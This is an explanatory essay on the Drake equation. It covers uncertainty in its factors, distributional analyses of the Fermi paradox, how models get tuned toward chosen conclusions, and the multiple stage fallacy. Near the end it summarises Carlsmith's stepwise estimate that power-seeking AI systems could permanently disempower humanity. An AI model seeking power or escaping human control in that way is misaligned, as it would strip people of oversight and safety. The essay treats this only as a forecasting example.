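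With the numbers in Drake's example, the geometric mean is about 83 years, so the figure of 10,000 must rest on other assumptions. The geometric mean is also the wrong average for this equation. N counts the civilizations present at one time, and in Drake's example nearly all of those would be the long-lived broadcasters, because they accumulate while the others disappear. The ordinary mean is correct, but it depends almost entirely on a guess about the motives of the longest-lived 1%.

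### Two calculations from published values

Values from the literature can give answers much further apart than those the Green Bank group got. The two calculations below use only values that someone has seriously proposed or that follow from a published argument.

| Factor | Pessimistic | Optimistic | Optimistic ÷ pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| R* | 1.5 | 3 | 2 |
| fp × ne × fl | 0.00001 | 0.026 | 2,600 |
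| fi | 0.000000001 | 1 | 1 billion |
| fc | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| L | 304 years | 1 billion years | 3.3 million |
| **N** | **9.1 × 10^−13** | **15.6 million** | **1.7 × 10^19** |

The pessimistic result means a detectable civilization appears in the galaxy about once every 330 trillion years, or 24,000 times the age of the universe. The optimistic result means the galaxy has one detectable civilization for every few thousand stars. The two results differ by 19 orders of magnitude, and the factors for intelligence and longevity account for about four fifths of that difference on the log scale.

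The low value for intelligence comes from the biologist Ernst Mayr, who observed that only one of the billions of species on Earth has become intelligent. But this factor is the fraction of planets with life that develop intelligence. If a planet with life produces billions of species, and one in a billion becomes intelligent, then a typical planet with life eventually gets an intelligent species. The optimists, who set this factor at 1, reason that life tends to grow more complex over time, but they also have evidence from only one planet.

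Estimates of longevity are no firmer. The writer Michael Shermer got 304 years by averaging the lifespans of 28 civilizations since the Roman Empire, but none of them could transmit to another star, and most had successors that kept their technology. The billion-year figure is based on astrobiologist David Grinspoon's suggestion that a sufficiently advanced civilization might overcome every threat to its survival. There is no example to check this against.

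The remaining large difference, a factor of 2,600, comes mostly from different assumptions about what a planet needs to support life. The low figure comes from Peter Ward and Donald Brownlee's rare Earth hypothesis that complex life requires many unusual conditions, such as a large moon and giant planets that draw off asteroids.

### What sixty years of measurement changed

In 1961 the rate of star formation was the only term in the equation with even a rough measured value. *Why alien hunters have spent 60 years finding new solutions* (Nadia Drake, 2021) recounts that astronomers found the first planets around other stars in the 1990s, and that NASA's Kepler telescope later showed that stars have at least one planet each on average. The fraction of stars with planets is therefore close to 1. The group in Green Bank had guessed 0.2 to 0.5 because about half of all stars are double and they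 expected planets only around single ones, but double stars turned out to have planets too.

Estimates of the rate of star formation have risen as well. Prantzos puts the rate at about 4 stars a year today and 10 a year averaged over the galaxy's history. Estimates of the number of suitable planets have fallen. Westby and Conselice (*The Astrobiological Copernican Weak and Strong Limits for Intelligent Life*, 2020) used Kepler's results to estimate that 19% of stars (range 10 to 39%) have a rocky planet in the habitable zone, the distances from a star at which the temperature could suit life.

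Multiplying the first three factors gives the number of suitable planets that form each year. The 1961 guesses give 0.2 to 2.5. The measured values give a similar range, 0.4 to 3.9, partly because the upward and downward corrections offset each other. Prantzos gets a lower figure, 0.1, mainly because he counts only stars fairly similar to the Sun, about a tenth of the total. The highest and lowest of these figures differ by a factor of about 40, largely because astronomers disagree about which stars and planets to include. They could settle part of that disagreement by agreeing on a definition.

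Nobody can do the same for the four remaining factors. Life appeared early on Earth, which Drake took as a sign that it starts easily. But intelligence took about four billion years to follow, so a planet where life started late might not have had time to produce observers. Any observers would therefore tend to find that life started early on their own planet, whether life is common or extremely rare.

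Even if astronomers measured the first three factors perfectly and everyone agreed on how often life begins, the pessimistic and optimistic calculations would still differ by a factor of 3.3 × 10^15. The measurements made so far have moved some of the doubt to later factors instead of removing it. Kepler could find a rocky planet at the right distance from its star, but it couldn't show whether the planet had plate tectonics. Someone who believes the rare Earth hypothesis can accept every planet Kepler found and lower the next factor to compensate.

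### Changing one factor

Westby and Conselice reached a much narrower answer by assuming that any suitable planet develops a communicating civilization on roughly the schedule Earth did. That fixes the three fractions for life, intelligence and communication at 1, and what remains is mostly astronomy. Their strictest version counts only stars between 4.5 and 5.5 billion years old that contain at least as much metal as the Sun:

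250 billion stars × 0.015 of the right age × 0.19 with a suitable planet × 0.50 with enough metal × (100 years ÷ 1 billion years) = 36

The final term is the chance that a civilization lasting 100 years exists now, rather than at some other point in the billion-year window. The 100-year lifetime is based on roughly how long humans have had radio. The resulting estimate is 36 civilizations, with a stated range of 4 to 211. It rises to 475 if civilizations can arise at any time after five billion years, or to 3,600 if they last 10,000 years instead of 100.

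Westby and Conselice describe 36 as a lower limit, since civilizations may last longer than a century. They also describe their numbers of inhabited planets as upper limits, since a suitable planet may never produce intelligence. The figure of 36 could therefore be too low or too high, so it is not a limit in either direction. If one suitable planet in a thousand produced a civilization, the estimate would be 0.036, but the range of 4 to 211 does not allow for that. They name the share of stars with suitable planets as their largest uncertainty, which is true only because they had already fixed the factors that are far less certain.

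The geologists Stern and Gerya (2024), in *The importance of continents, oceans and plate tectonics*, lowered the answer by adding two fractions to the equation, one for planets with both continents and oceans, and one for those where plate tectonics has lasted at least half a billion years. They estimate that the product of the two is between 0.00003 and 0.002 at most. They argue that simple life must begin in water, while technology requires dry land. Microbes dominated Earth for about three billion years, and they argue that complex life took off when modern plate tectonics began, less than a billion years ago, because colliding plates raised mountains and erosion then carried phosphorus and other nutrients into the sea.

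That divides any earlier answer by at least 500, and perhaps by more than 33,000. The top of the 1961 range falls from 50 million civilizations to at most 100,000, and the bottom falls from 20 to at most 0.04. The argument depends on the timing of events on one planet, which Stern and Gerya acknowledge is controversial. Many geologists think plate tectonics began billions of years earlier, in which case it can't explain why complex life appeared when it did.

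When people proposed new factors, Drake's standard reply was that the existing ones already contained them. By that reasoning, Stern and Gerya have lowered the factor for intelligence, which the 1961 group had set at 1, rather than found a missing factor. Space.com's *The great silence* reports that they see it in much the same way, with their two fractions multiplying to give that factor. A modeller who keeps Mayr's low value for intelligence and then adds plate tectonics may therefore be counting the same obstacle twice. Every added fraction also lowers the estimated number of civilizations in the galaxy.

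*Exo-Geoscience Perspectives Beyond Habitability*, a review from January 2026, starts with the galaxy's 100 billion stars, up to 2% of which could host a planet with an atmosphere like Earth's. It puts the chance that such a planet actually has that atmosphere at about 1 in 10,000, which leaves roughly 100,000 planets. It then allows for the right balance of land and water and for plate tectonics, whose likelihood it calls difficult to judge. This lowers the odds of an Earth-like biosphere to about 1 in 100 million per star, or about 1,000 such biospheres in the galaxy. The estimate does not include the chance that intelligence evolves.

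Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, keep the factors unchanged and add the observation that humans exist. Most writers follow the physicist Brandon Carter in treating this as uninformative, because observers will always find themselves on a planet where life arose, however rare that is. Baak and Snoek argue that the chance should be judged as it stood beforehand. If a coin lands heads ten times in a row, the run is evidence that the coin has two heads, even though it has already happened. They calculate that a model must predict at least 0.051 civilizations in the observable universe, or 8 × 10^−13 per galaxy, to leave a 5% chance of at least one. The pessimistic calculation above gives 9.1 × 10^−13 per galaxy, just over this minimum.

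They also applied this limit to the ranges in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018), which lowered the probability that humans are alone in the observable universe from 26% to 2.4%. The coin example omits the difficulty that nobody would exist to observe a universe without life, whereas someone sees the coin however it lands. The choice between the two figures therefore depends on how to reason from one's own existence, which is disputed and cannot be settled by telescope observations.

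### The critics and the defenders

Steven Dick, a historian of astronomy, doubted that any other equation in the history of science had given values eight orders of magnitude apart. He complained that "each scientist seems to bring his own prejudices and assumptions to the problem". Sandberg and colleagues, who quote him, found published answers spanning 11 orders of magnitude.

The history of these estimates supports Dick. Prantzos lists estimates from the 1960s of 2 million, 1 million, and fewer than 100 civilizations, all based on essentially the same evidence. He notes that the number of stars in the galaxy impresses mainly astronomers, while biologists in particular remain sceptical, so a person's profession partly predicts their answer. Average estimates also fell after the early years, although nobody had discovered anything about life on other planets in the meantime.

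In *Aliens Cause Global Warming*, a lecture at the California Institute of Technology, the novelist Michael Crichton (2003) said that none of the equation's terms can be known and most cannot even be estimated. People therefore fill them with guesses, which he called "merely expressions of prejudice". He argued that the equation can have any value from billions to zero, and that "an expression that can mean anything means nothing". He concluded that the search for extraterrestrial intelligence is a religion.

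Crichton got some of this wrong. He put the Green Bank meeting in 1960, a year early. The version of the equation he used, popularised by Carl Sagan, begins with the number of stars in the galaxy, which astronomers know to within a factor of about four. That makes his first term one of the more precisely known numbers in the subject. The answer also can't be zero, because humanity counts as one civilisation. A guess can also be more than prejudice, as the 1961 guess about planets shows. It had a stated reason, and astronomers later checked it and found it too low by a factor of two to five.

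Crichton's larger purpose was to discredit other models by comparing them to the Drake equation. He wrote out a similar product for nuclear winter, the cooling that might follow a nuclear war, and said that none of its variables could be determined. But the first two were the number and size of the warheads, and the countries that own the warheads know both. Multiplying a string of factors doesn't make a model meaningless. Fermi's estimate of the number of piano tuners does the same, and it works because people know roughly how many homes have pianos.

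Defenders of the equation usually say it was never meant to produce a number. Jill Tarter, a pioneer of the search, told Nadia Drake that it is "a great way to organize our ignorance". Drake always described it as the agenda for a meeting, and he knew that the answer would be "only as good as the thing we knew the least about". *Indigenizing the Drake Equation* (2026) likewise calls computing N largely an academic exercise, and says the equation is valuable because it reminds people of what they don't know. Even Crichton allowed that untestable theories can be useful for teaching.

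Tarter and Drake are right about the list, which separated questions for astronomers from questions for biologists. Astronomers have since answered most of theirs. The equation can also support conclusions that don't depend on the unknown values. Prantzos used his figure of 0.1 suitable planets a year to show that two neighbouring civilizations could exchange messages only if civilizations keep transmitting for roughly 10,000 years. If they last less time, too few exist at once, and the nearest is too far away for a reply to arrive in time. This holds even if every suitable planet produces a civilization, and rarer life would make such an exchange harder.

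Other defences of the equation are overstated. Scientific American credits Drake with quantifying our ignorance and putting bounds on it, but the equation supplies only an upper bound. A fraction can't exceed 1, but nothing in the equation stops the fraction for life from being 10^−30. Drake argued that the equation is the opposite of speculative because everything in it has already happened at least once, but one occurrence shows only that a fraction is above zero.

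Dick and Crichton are right about N itself, and the reply that the equation was only an agenda doesn't cover every use its defenders have made of it. In the anniversary interview, Drake divided perhaps 100 billion stars by his 10,000 civilizations, got one civilization per 10 million stars, and said that anyone designing a realistic search should plan for 10 million stars. If civilizations last 70 years, the same division gives 1.4 billion stars. If 1% of them broadcast for a billion years, it gives 10,000 stars. All three lifetimes are Drake's own, and nothing in the equation justifies designing a search for 10 million stars rather than either of the other numbers.

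## What changes when single guesses are replaced by ranges

Drake's three lifetimes led to three different searches, and he picked one. He could instead have kept all three lifetimes, given each a probability, and worked out how likely each answer was. Sandberg and colleagues did this for the whole equation in 2018 to address the Fermi paradox. As Prantzos recounts, Fermi, the physicist who asked about piano tuners, asked over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was. If the galaxy has many civilizations, some should have had time to reach Earth. Sandberg and colleagues argue that the lack of any sign of them is surprising only if we treat rough guesses as known values.

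### A toy galaxy

They begin with an invented example. Nine factors multiply to give the probability that a star has a civilization, and the galaxy has 100 billion stars. All anyone knows about each factor is that it lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. Someone who works with point estimates sets each factor to the midpoint, 0.1:

0.1^9 × 100,000,000,000 = 100 civilizations

If civilizations arise independently and a galaxy has 100 on average, the chance of finding none is e^−100, or about 3.7 × 10^−44, so an empty galaxy would be very hard to explain.

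The alternative is to draw all nine factors at random from their ranges, calculate the chance of an empty galaxy, and repeat. Averaged over many draws, that chance is 21.45%. The average number of civilizations is still 100, but it now comes from a minority of crowded galaxies, and in half of the draws the expected number is below nine. A factor can't be more than twice its midpoint, but it can be a tenth of it or less. Each factor has a 5% chance of being below 0.01, so there is a 37% chance that at least one of the nine is. If all nine were at their maximum of 0.2, the galaxy would have 51,200 civilizations, so a few draws with high values are enough to keep the average at 100.

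This result depends on each draw fixing a factor for the whole galaxy, so that life is either hard to start everywhere or easy to start everywhere. Nobody knows which, and having more stars doesn't reduce that uncertainty. If the factors instead varied independently from star to star, with an average of 0.1, the variation would even out over 100 billion stars, and the chance of an empty galaxy would go back to 3.7 × 10^−44.

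Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018) illustrates the argument with a coin flip. God makes 10 billion alien civilizations if the coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. The mean is 5 billion, but nobody should be astonished to see an empty sky. The post calls the mean meaningless in this case, and it is certainly the wrong figure for judging whether the galaxy is empty. It is the right figure for some other purposes, such as budgeting for many projects. A government that builds a thousand unrelated projects will pay about the mean cost per project, and it will run short if it budgets for the median.

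### How far the mean can drift from the median

Ten years earlier, Maccone (2008), in *The Statistical Drake Equation*, had already replaced Drake's seven numbers with seven random variables. Since products of many independent factors tend towards a lognormal distribution, Maccone concluded that N is lognormal whatever the distributions of the separate factors look like. For a lognormal quantity the mean and the median are related by a simple formula, which also follows from the one in *Evo-SETI*, a later paper on the same approach:

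mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, and one order of magnitude is 2.303 on that scale. If σ is two orders of magnitude, or 4.605, then σ²/2 is 10.6 and the mean is about 40,000 times the median.

| Typical error, either way | Mean ÷ median | Chance that the true value exceeds the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 1.3 | 36% |
| Factor of 10 | 14 | 12% |
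| Factor of 100 | 40,000 | 1% |
| Factor of 1,000 | 23 billion | 0.03% |

The ratio of mean to median grows so fast because the formula squares σ and then puts it in an exponent. The choice between the two hardly mattered for the piano tuners, but a forecaster who is typically wrong by a factor of 100 and reports the mean is giving a number they consider 99% likely to be too high.

Maccone's theorem gives the shape of the distribution but not its width, which has to be supplied separately. *The Statistical Fermi Paradox* applies the method to ten inputs that determine how many habitable planets the galaxy has. It takes their averages from a 1964 source and assumes a standard deviation of 10% for each, although nobody in 1964 had found a planet around another star. *Astrobiology*, a later paper that uses Maccone's method, splits the equation into 49 levels and describes the approach as more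 reliable the more levels it has. Extra levels bring the shape closer to a lognormal but don't make the input ranges more accurate. Prantzos, who was unimpressed by statistical treatments in general, thought the unknown average of L mattered more than the equally unknown shape of its distribution.

*A Stationary Drake Equation Distribution as a Balance of Birth-Death Processes* (2021) distinguishes the average number of civilizations, which the equation gives, from the actual number, which fluctuates around it. Maccone's lognormal therefore describes what a modeller believes about the average. When the average, N, is 1, the galaxy is empty about 37% of the time, so "N is below 1" is a convenient but inexact threshold for "probably alone". Baak and Snoek calculate that if the average is 1 and one civilization is known to exist, the chance of at least one other is 42%. At an average of 0.5,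 it is 23%.

### The real equation, with two sets of ranges

Sandberg and colleagues then ran the Drake equation itself in two ways. For the first, they collected published estimates of each factor, picked one at random for every factor, multiplied them, and repeated the process many times. For the second, they wrote down ranges of their own:

| Factor | Range |
|---|---|
| Stars formed per year | 1 to 100 |
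| Fraction of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| Suitable planets per star with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| Fraction where life appears | almost 0 to 1, by a separate method |
| Fraction of those where intelligence evolves | 0.001 to 1 |
| Fraction of those that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
| Years of detectability | 100 to 10 billion |

All of these are log-uniform except the fraction for life. The results were:

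| Analysis | Mean N | Median N | Chance that N is below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published estimates, recombined | 53 million | 100 | 30% |
| The authors' own ranges | 27 million | 0.32 | 52% |

In the second analysis the chance that N is below 1 for the whole observable universe was 38%.

The first analysis implies a 30% chance that N is below 1, even though most of the people who supplied the numbers were optimists. Sandberg and colleagues note that sceptics seldom publish estimates, so the collection is skewed towards high values. It is also only a survey of opinion, and recombining the estimates at random discards any correlation between them. For example, an astronomer who is hopeful about life may also be hopeful about intelligence.

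In the second analysis, the mean is 84 million times the median. Lonnie Chrisman, Max Henrion and colleagues at the modelling software company Lumina rebuilt the calculation. When they replaced each distribution with its median, the product was 2,000 civilizations, with practically no chance of an empty galaxy. The same stated beliefs about the factors therefore yield 0.32 civilizations if the modeller takes the median of the products, 2,000 if they take the product of the medians, and 27 million if they take the mean.

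These estimates don't yet account for the fact that astronomers have detected nothing. Sandberg and colleagues tried several ways of including it. If the silence means only that astronomers have checked some stars and heard no signal, the 52% rises to 53%. Under stronger assumptions, such as that a spreading civilization would have settled the galaxy by now, it rises to as much as 99.6%. *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021) gives a reason to distrust the high end. Astronomers understand so little about how detectable alien technology would be that it isn't clear the paradox needs a solution.

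### The factor that decides the answer

Most of the result comes from the origin of life. Sandberg and colleagues start with *x*, the average number of times life would begin on a suitable planet, which they get from a rate per unit of volume and time. The fraction of planets with life is then the chance of at least one beginning:

f_l = 1 − e^(−x)

They gave *x* a lognormal distribution with a median of 1 and, by their own judgment, a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. With a spread that wide, *x* is hardly ever close to 1. It is either so large that life starts on practically every suitable planet, or so small that it starts on practically none, and the two cases are equally likely. The model is therefore close to Slate Star Codex's coin. Lumina found that if life starts on every suitable planet, the chance that N is below 1 is 10%. In the other half of cases it works out at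 about 94%:

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 94% = 52%

Sandberg and colleagues also tested whether this factor alone could support the conclusion by setting the other six to their most favourable values. The chance that N is below 1 was still 41%.

The chemistry makes a range of fifty orders of magnitude plausible. RNA, a molecule that may have carried the first genes, is a chain of four kinds of unit. A particular chain of 83 units is one possibility among 4^83, or about 10^50. If life required one such chain to assemble by chance, suitable planets without life would vastly outnumber those with it. If a much shorter chain would do, or if a great many different chains would, life might be common. Nobody knows which, and because the number of possible chains grows exponentially with length, a modest uncertainty about the length required produces an enormous uncertainty about the rate at which life arises.

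Lumina nevertheless considers the spread implausibly large, and neither Lumina nor Baak and Snoek could reproduce the published 52%. Both got 48%, and Baak and Snoek got 26% for the observable universe instead of 38%. Lumina checked the original code but could not find the reason. A difference in the units of the "50" would explain it. Lumina reports that the middle half of its distribution for *x* runs from 2 × 10^−15 to 4 × 10^14, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 50 in natural logarithms, or 22 orders of magnitude. With a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, the same calculation gives 52% and about 39%, almost exactly the published figures.

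The middle two rows below are the published results, and the outer two come from repeating the calculation with other spreads.

| Standard deviation of *x*, orders of magnitude | Chance that N is below 1 in the galaxy | In the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41% | 8% |
| 22 | 48% | 26% |
| 50 | 52% | 38% |
| 100 | 54% | 44% |

The width of the distribution barely matters for the galaxy once it is very large, but it matters a great deal for the observable universe, because only extremely small values of *x* could leave so many planets empty. The median of *x* also matters. Moving it up or down by 25 orders of magnitude, half of the stated standard deviation, changes 52% to about 35% or 70%. No measurement supports a median of one origin per planet, though it is a natural choice if one knows nothing.

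### Choosing distributions instead of numbers

Steven Dick complained that each scientist brings assumptions to the Drake equation, and ranges don't remove them. A modeller has to decide where each range ends, how to spread the probability inside it and which factors move together. Readers will find these choices harder to judge than a single estimate, such as that one family in five owns a piano, because very few people have an opinion on whether a standard deviation should be 22 orders of magnitude or 50.

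Sandberg and colleagues themselves describe the origin of life in two ways. One is the lognormal distribution above. The other splits *x* into a rate, a volume and a time, and gives each a log-uniform range. Lumina ran both, along with milder alternatives. A calculation in the discussion below its article extends three of them, and the case in which life always starts, to a cluster of 2,000 galaxies:

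| Assumption about the origin of life | Chance that N is below 1, one galaxy | 2,000 galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| Rate, volume and time, each log-uniform | 84% | 81% |
| Lognormal rate | 48% | 38% |
| A fraction averaging 9%, with no extreme low values | 23% | 1% |
| Life starts on every suitable planet | 10% | 0.05% |

In every row, there is at least a one in ten chance that N is below 1 for the galaxy, so an empty galaxy would be no great surprise under any of the four assumptions. The same claim about anything much larger does not hold under all four, because it depends on how much probability the modeller gives to life being almost impossibly rare.

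Other authors have reached quite different probabilities for the observable universe. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016) gives an 18% chance that aliens exist there, and between 1.4% and 47% under other assumptions. Sandberg and colleagues' ranges imply a 62% chance that N is at least 1. Baak and Snoek, who count humanity as evidence, get 97.6%. In our galaxy, the same step lowers the chance that N is below 1 only from 48% to 32%. The three analyses define the question slightly differently, but observations of other planets don't explain a gap this wide.

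Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, show how directly a choice of distribution can produce a conclusion. They reduce the equation to one ratio, the rate at which civilizations appear at an empty site divided by the rate at which they disappear from an occupied one. In a steady state, the fraction of sites that are occupied is

F = ratio ÷ (1 + ratio)

If the ratio is log-uniform over a very wide range, F is nearly always close to 0 or close to 1. With a range from 10^−20 to 10^20, the chance that F lies between 1% and 99% is 10%, and with 10^−50 to 10^50 it is 4%. Kipping and Lewis reject a full galaxy, partly because Earth itself had no technology for most of its history. That leaves a nearly empty galaxy, unless the ratio falls in a narrow band.

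Sandberg and colleagues have a better reason than mathematical convenience for giving two peaks to their distribution of the fraction of suitable planets where life arises. The physicist Edwin Jaynes imagined someone dropping an unknown compound into many beakers of water. It will probably dissolve in nearly all of them or in nearly none, because an even split would require the small differences between beakers to fall on both sides of the exact point at which it dissolves. Similarly, life may arise on nearly all suitable planets or on nearly none. This analogy supports the two peaks, but it doesn't show how much probability belongs in each.

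One commenter on Lumina's article accused Sandberg and colleagues of sidestepping the dispute. Optimists think N is large and pessimists think it is tiny, so anyone who gives each side even odds will find a 50% chance that humans are alone without learning who is right. The description is fair, but it doesn't defeat the argument. There is a paradox only if somebody can confidently rule out a very small value for every factor, and Sandberg and colleagues need only point out that the optimists never showed they could. Their argument removes a reason for surprise at the silence, but it gives no independent reason to believe that the galaxy is empty.

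### When the factors move together

Sandberg and colleagues sampled each factor independently. This affects their main result less than one might expect, because the origin of life outweighs the other six factors. If those six rose and fell in perfect step, the 52% figure would become about 61%.

For a different question the correlation decides the answer. The economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have argued that finding life on another planet would be bad news for humanity. If life starts easily and the sky is still silent, something later on must usually stop civilizations from spreading, and humans may not have met it yet. Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, tested this argument with three unknown probabilities:

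- *r*, that a suitable planet develops simple life
- *s*, that simple life leads to a civilization like ours
- *q*, that such a civilization becomes visible across the universe

They first gave each probability a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, then a log-uniform one between 10^−100 and 1. In both cases the three probabilities were independent, and the discovery of simple life elsewhere lowered the expected value of *q*, as Hanson and Bostrom had argued. In a third version, all three were log-uniform but always equal, as they might be if some universes favour complexity at every stage and others at none. The same discovery then raised the expected value of *q*, so the assumed correlation changed it from bad news to good.

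Verendel and Häggström consider perfect correlation too extreme, although they show that a less rigid version gives the same reversal. They are equally critical of the uniform distribution, which many people take to be neutral. It gives a probability of only 10^−50 to *r* being below 10^−50, so it all but rules out the kind of rare chemical accident that might have started life. They also describe the lower limit of 10^−100 in their other versions as somewhat arbitrary. Such choices lose influence as data accumulate, but they keep nearly all of it when the only data point is one inhabited planet.

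### What a simulation cannot supply

Ranges correct false confidence and show which inputs a conclusion depends on, but they can't show whether the equation is the right one. Centauri Dreams' *361 Civilizations in the Galaxy?* (2009) describes the astronomer Duncan Forgan's Monte Carlo simulations of life in the galaxy under different scenarios. One scenario produced 361 civilizations, and another, in which asteroid impacts carry life from planet to planet, produced 37,964. Running either simulation longer would make its average more precise, but it wouldn't show whether asteroids spread life, and the Drake equation has no separate factor for that process.

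The software also won't flag an impossible answer. The highest values in Sandberg and colleagues' ranges multiply to a trillion civilizations, more than the number of stars in the galaxy. Kipping and Lewis point out that the equation sets no limit on how many places there are to occupy, so they had to add one themselves.

Missing knowledge also has to come from outside the model, although a simulation can help show where it would be most useful. Lumina calculated what would follow if a probe found microbes on Saturn's moon Titan, raising the estimated number of habitable places to include moons and updating the fraction where life arises. The chance that N is below 1 in the galaxy fell from 48.5% with the lognormal distribution and 84% with the log-uniform one to 6.6% with both, an agreement that more simulation alone could not have produced.

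## How a model can be tuned to a chosen conclusion

Sandberg and colleagues had published their ranges, so Lumina could test them, but rerunning a model can't reveal why a modeller chose one range over another. Sometimes the modeller has tuned the model, which means choosing its inputs or structure so that the output supports a conclusion they already hold. People can do this without noticing.

Suppose the evidence supports a satellite mass of 20 to 80 kilograms per kilowatt. An honest modeller takes 40, the midpoint on a log scale, and accepts the resulting cost. A modeller who tunes tries 40, finds that orbit looks too expensive, thinks harder about lightweight designs and settles on 25. A fraudulent modeller measures 60 on a prototype and reports 25. Anyone with access to the prototype can expose the fraud, but nobody can detect the tuning from the number alone, because 25 is within the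 range the evidence allows. Tuning differs from honest uncertainty because the modeller would have chosen differently if the same choice had moved the result away from the conclusion they wanted.

### Twenty-nine analyses of one data set

Honest choices can also produce very different answers. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave the same data to 29 teams, 61 analysts in all, and asked whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Each team chose its own statistical method and which other variables to adjust for. The 29 analyses used 21 different combinations of those variables.

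Each team reported an odds ratio, which is the odds of a red card for a dark-skinned player divided by the odds for a light-skinned one. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias against dark-skinned players, and nine found no significant relationship. The analysts' prior beliefs did not readily explain the differences in their results.

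A wide spread of answers therefore doesn't prove that anyone tuned a model, but it does show how much room there is for tuning. An analyst who wanted to find bias, or to find none, could have run several of these analyses and published the one that gave the desired result. These teams also had records of real matches to work from, while someone forecasting the cost of a system that nobody has built has fewer facts to limit the choice of analysis.

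### How defensible choices add up

The simplest way to tune a model is to shift every input slightly in the same direction. Raising each of seven factors by 39% makes their product ten times larger, and readers may still find each value reasonable.

A modeler can reach a chosen conclusion just as well by selecting which inputs to include. Someone who dislikes a project can keep looking for costs after its supporters have stopped, and every cost that either side lists may be real.

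The choice of comparison can change a model's conclusion even if the estimate for the new system stays fixed. Forethought, for instance, gives orbit a 5% advantage over the cheapest option on the ground. Orbit would have looked better against a more expensive ground option.

Checking only unwelcome results is harder to spot, because each step looks like good practice. Suppose a project will cost $100 million, and a model of it contains six mistakes. Three each multiply the cost by 1.2 and three each divide it by 1.2, so they cancel out and the model gives the right answer. Its author had hoped for less than $80 million, so they search for mistakes that made the cost too high, find all three and correct them. The model now gives $58 million, so the author stops looking and the other three mistakes remain. The estimate is now 42% too low, even though every correction was right.

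### Splitting a forecast into steps

Forecasts of whether something will happen are particularly easy to tune through the choice of inputs. The forecaster lists the steps that must all succeed, gives each one a probability and multiplies the probabilities together. With ten steps, the result is 35% if each has a probability of 0.9, 11% at 0.8 and 0.6% at 0.6. Few people could defend 0.9 over 0.8 for a step that nobody has attempted, but the choice changes the answer by a factor of about three.

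Eliezer Yudkowsky warned against this method in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His main example was an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver had listed six stages that Trump needed to survive and given him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had survived four. By Silver's estimates, he had a 25% chance of surviving the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

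Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, blames three mistakes:

- The forecaster uses the probability of each step as it looks today, when the calculation needs its probability given that every earlier step has succeeded. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought, which makes the fifth easier. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know this rarely adjust enough, because it is hard to imagine having been surprised four times.
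- There may be other ways to reach the outcome, so some of the listed steps may not be necessary.
- People avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1. Anyone who lists enough steps can therefore make almost any event look unlikely, even if the reader supplies the numbers.

Some of Yudkowsky's readers objected to the word "fallacy". Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one takes the earlier steps into account and every step is necessary. One commenter, who had taken part in a large forecasting tournament called the Good Judgment Project, recalled that its best forecasters split questions up this way all the time. Yudkowsky had also attacked Jeff Kaufman's estimate, which had about thirty steps, of the chance that doctors could one day revive people frozen after death (cryonics). Kaufman answered in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), and readers pointed out that Yudkowsky had not shown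 which of the thirty probabilities were wrong. Their objection was fair, because the number of steps is a reason to check an estimate but doesn't by itself show that it is too low.

The opposite mistake is to leave out necessary steps. Someone who is 90% sure that a new rocket will work, but forgets four further requirements with an 80% chance each, will estimate 90% when the answer is 37%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes another problem, in which an optimist lists many alternative routes to the same outcome. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. If the true chance of each is 3%, that falls to 26%.

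### Two AI forecasts built from steps

Two well-known forecasts about AI used this method. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He gave a 65% chance that people could build sufficiently capable systems by then, 80% that they would have strong incentives to, and 40% that safe versions would be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still looked attractive to deploy. The remaining steps were that some systems would seek power in harmful ways (65%), that this would grow until humans lost control for good (40%), and that the result would be a catastrophe (95%):

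0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 5%

Carlsmith made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, so he avoided Yudkowsky's first mistake in form. He was also worried about AI, so a wish to dismiss the risk doesn't explain the low figure. The figure is fragile, though. Raising the first five probabilities by ten percentage points each gives 12%, and lowering them by ten gives 1.8%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10%. But leaving out steps would also have changed the answer a lot. Someone who considered only whether capable systems were possible and whether safe ones were much harder to build would have arrived at 26%.

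Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders estimated a much lower probability in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). They were forecasting AI that could do nearly all valuable work for no more than a human would charge.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI systems learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running one costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
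| Industry builds cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Industry greatly expands production of chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not | 90% |
| Wars do not | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Economic depressions do not | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

No single step accounts for the 0.4% estimate. Raising the lowest of the ten probabilities from 16% to 100% would bring the overall probability to only 2.5%. But halving the estimated chance of failure at every step would raise it to 12%, thirty times the original estimate, even though each of the ten changes might look modest.

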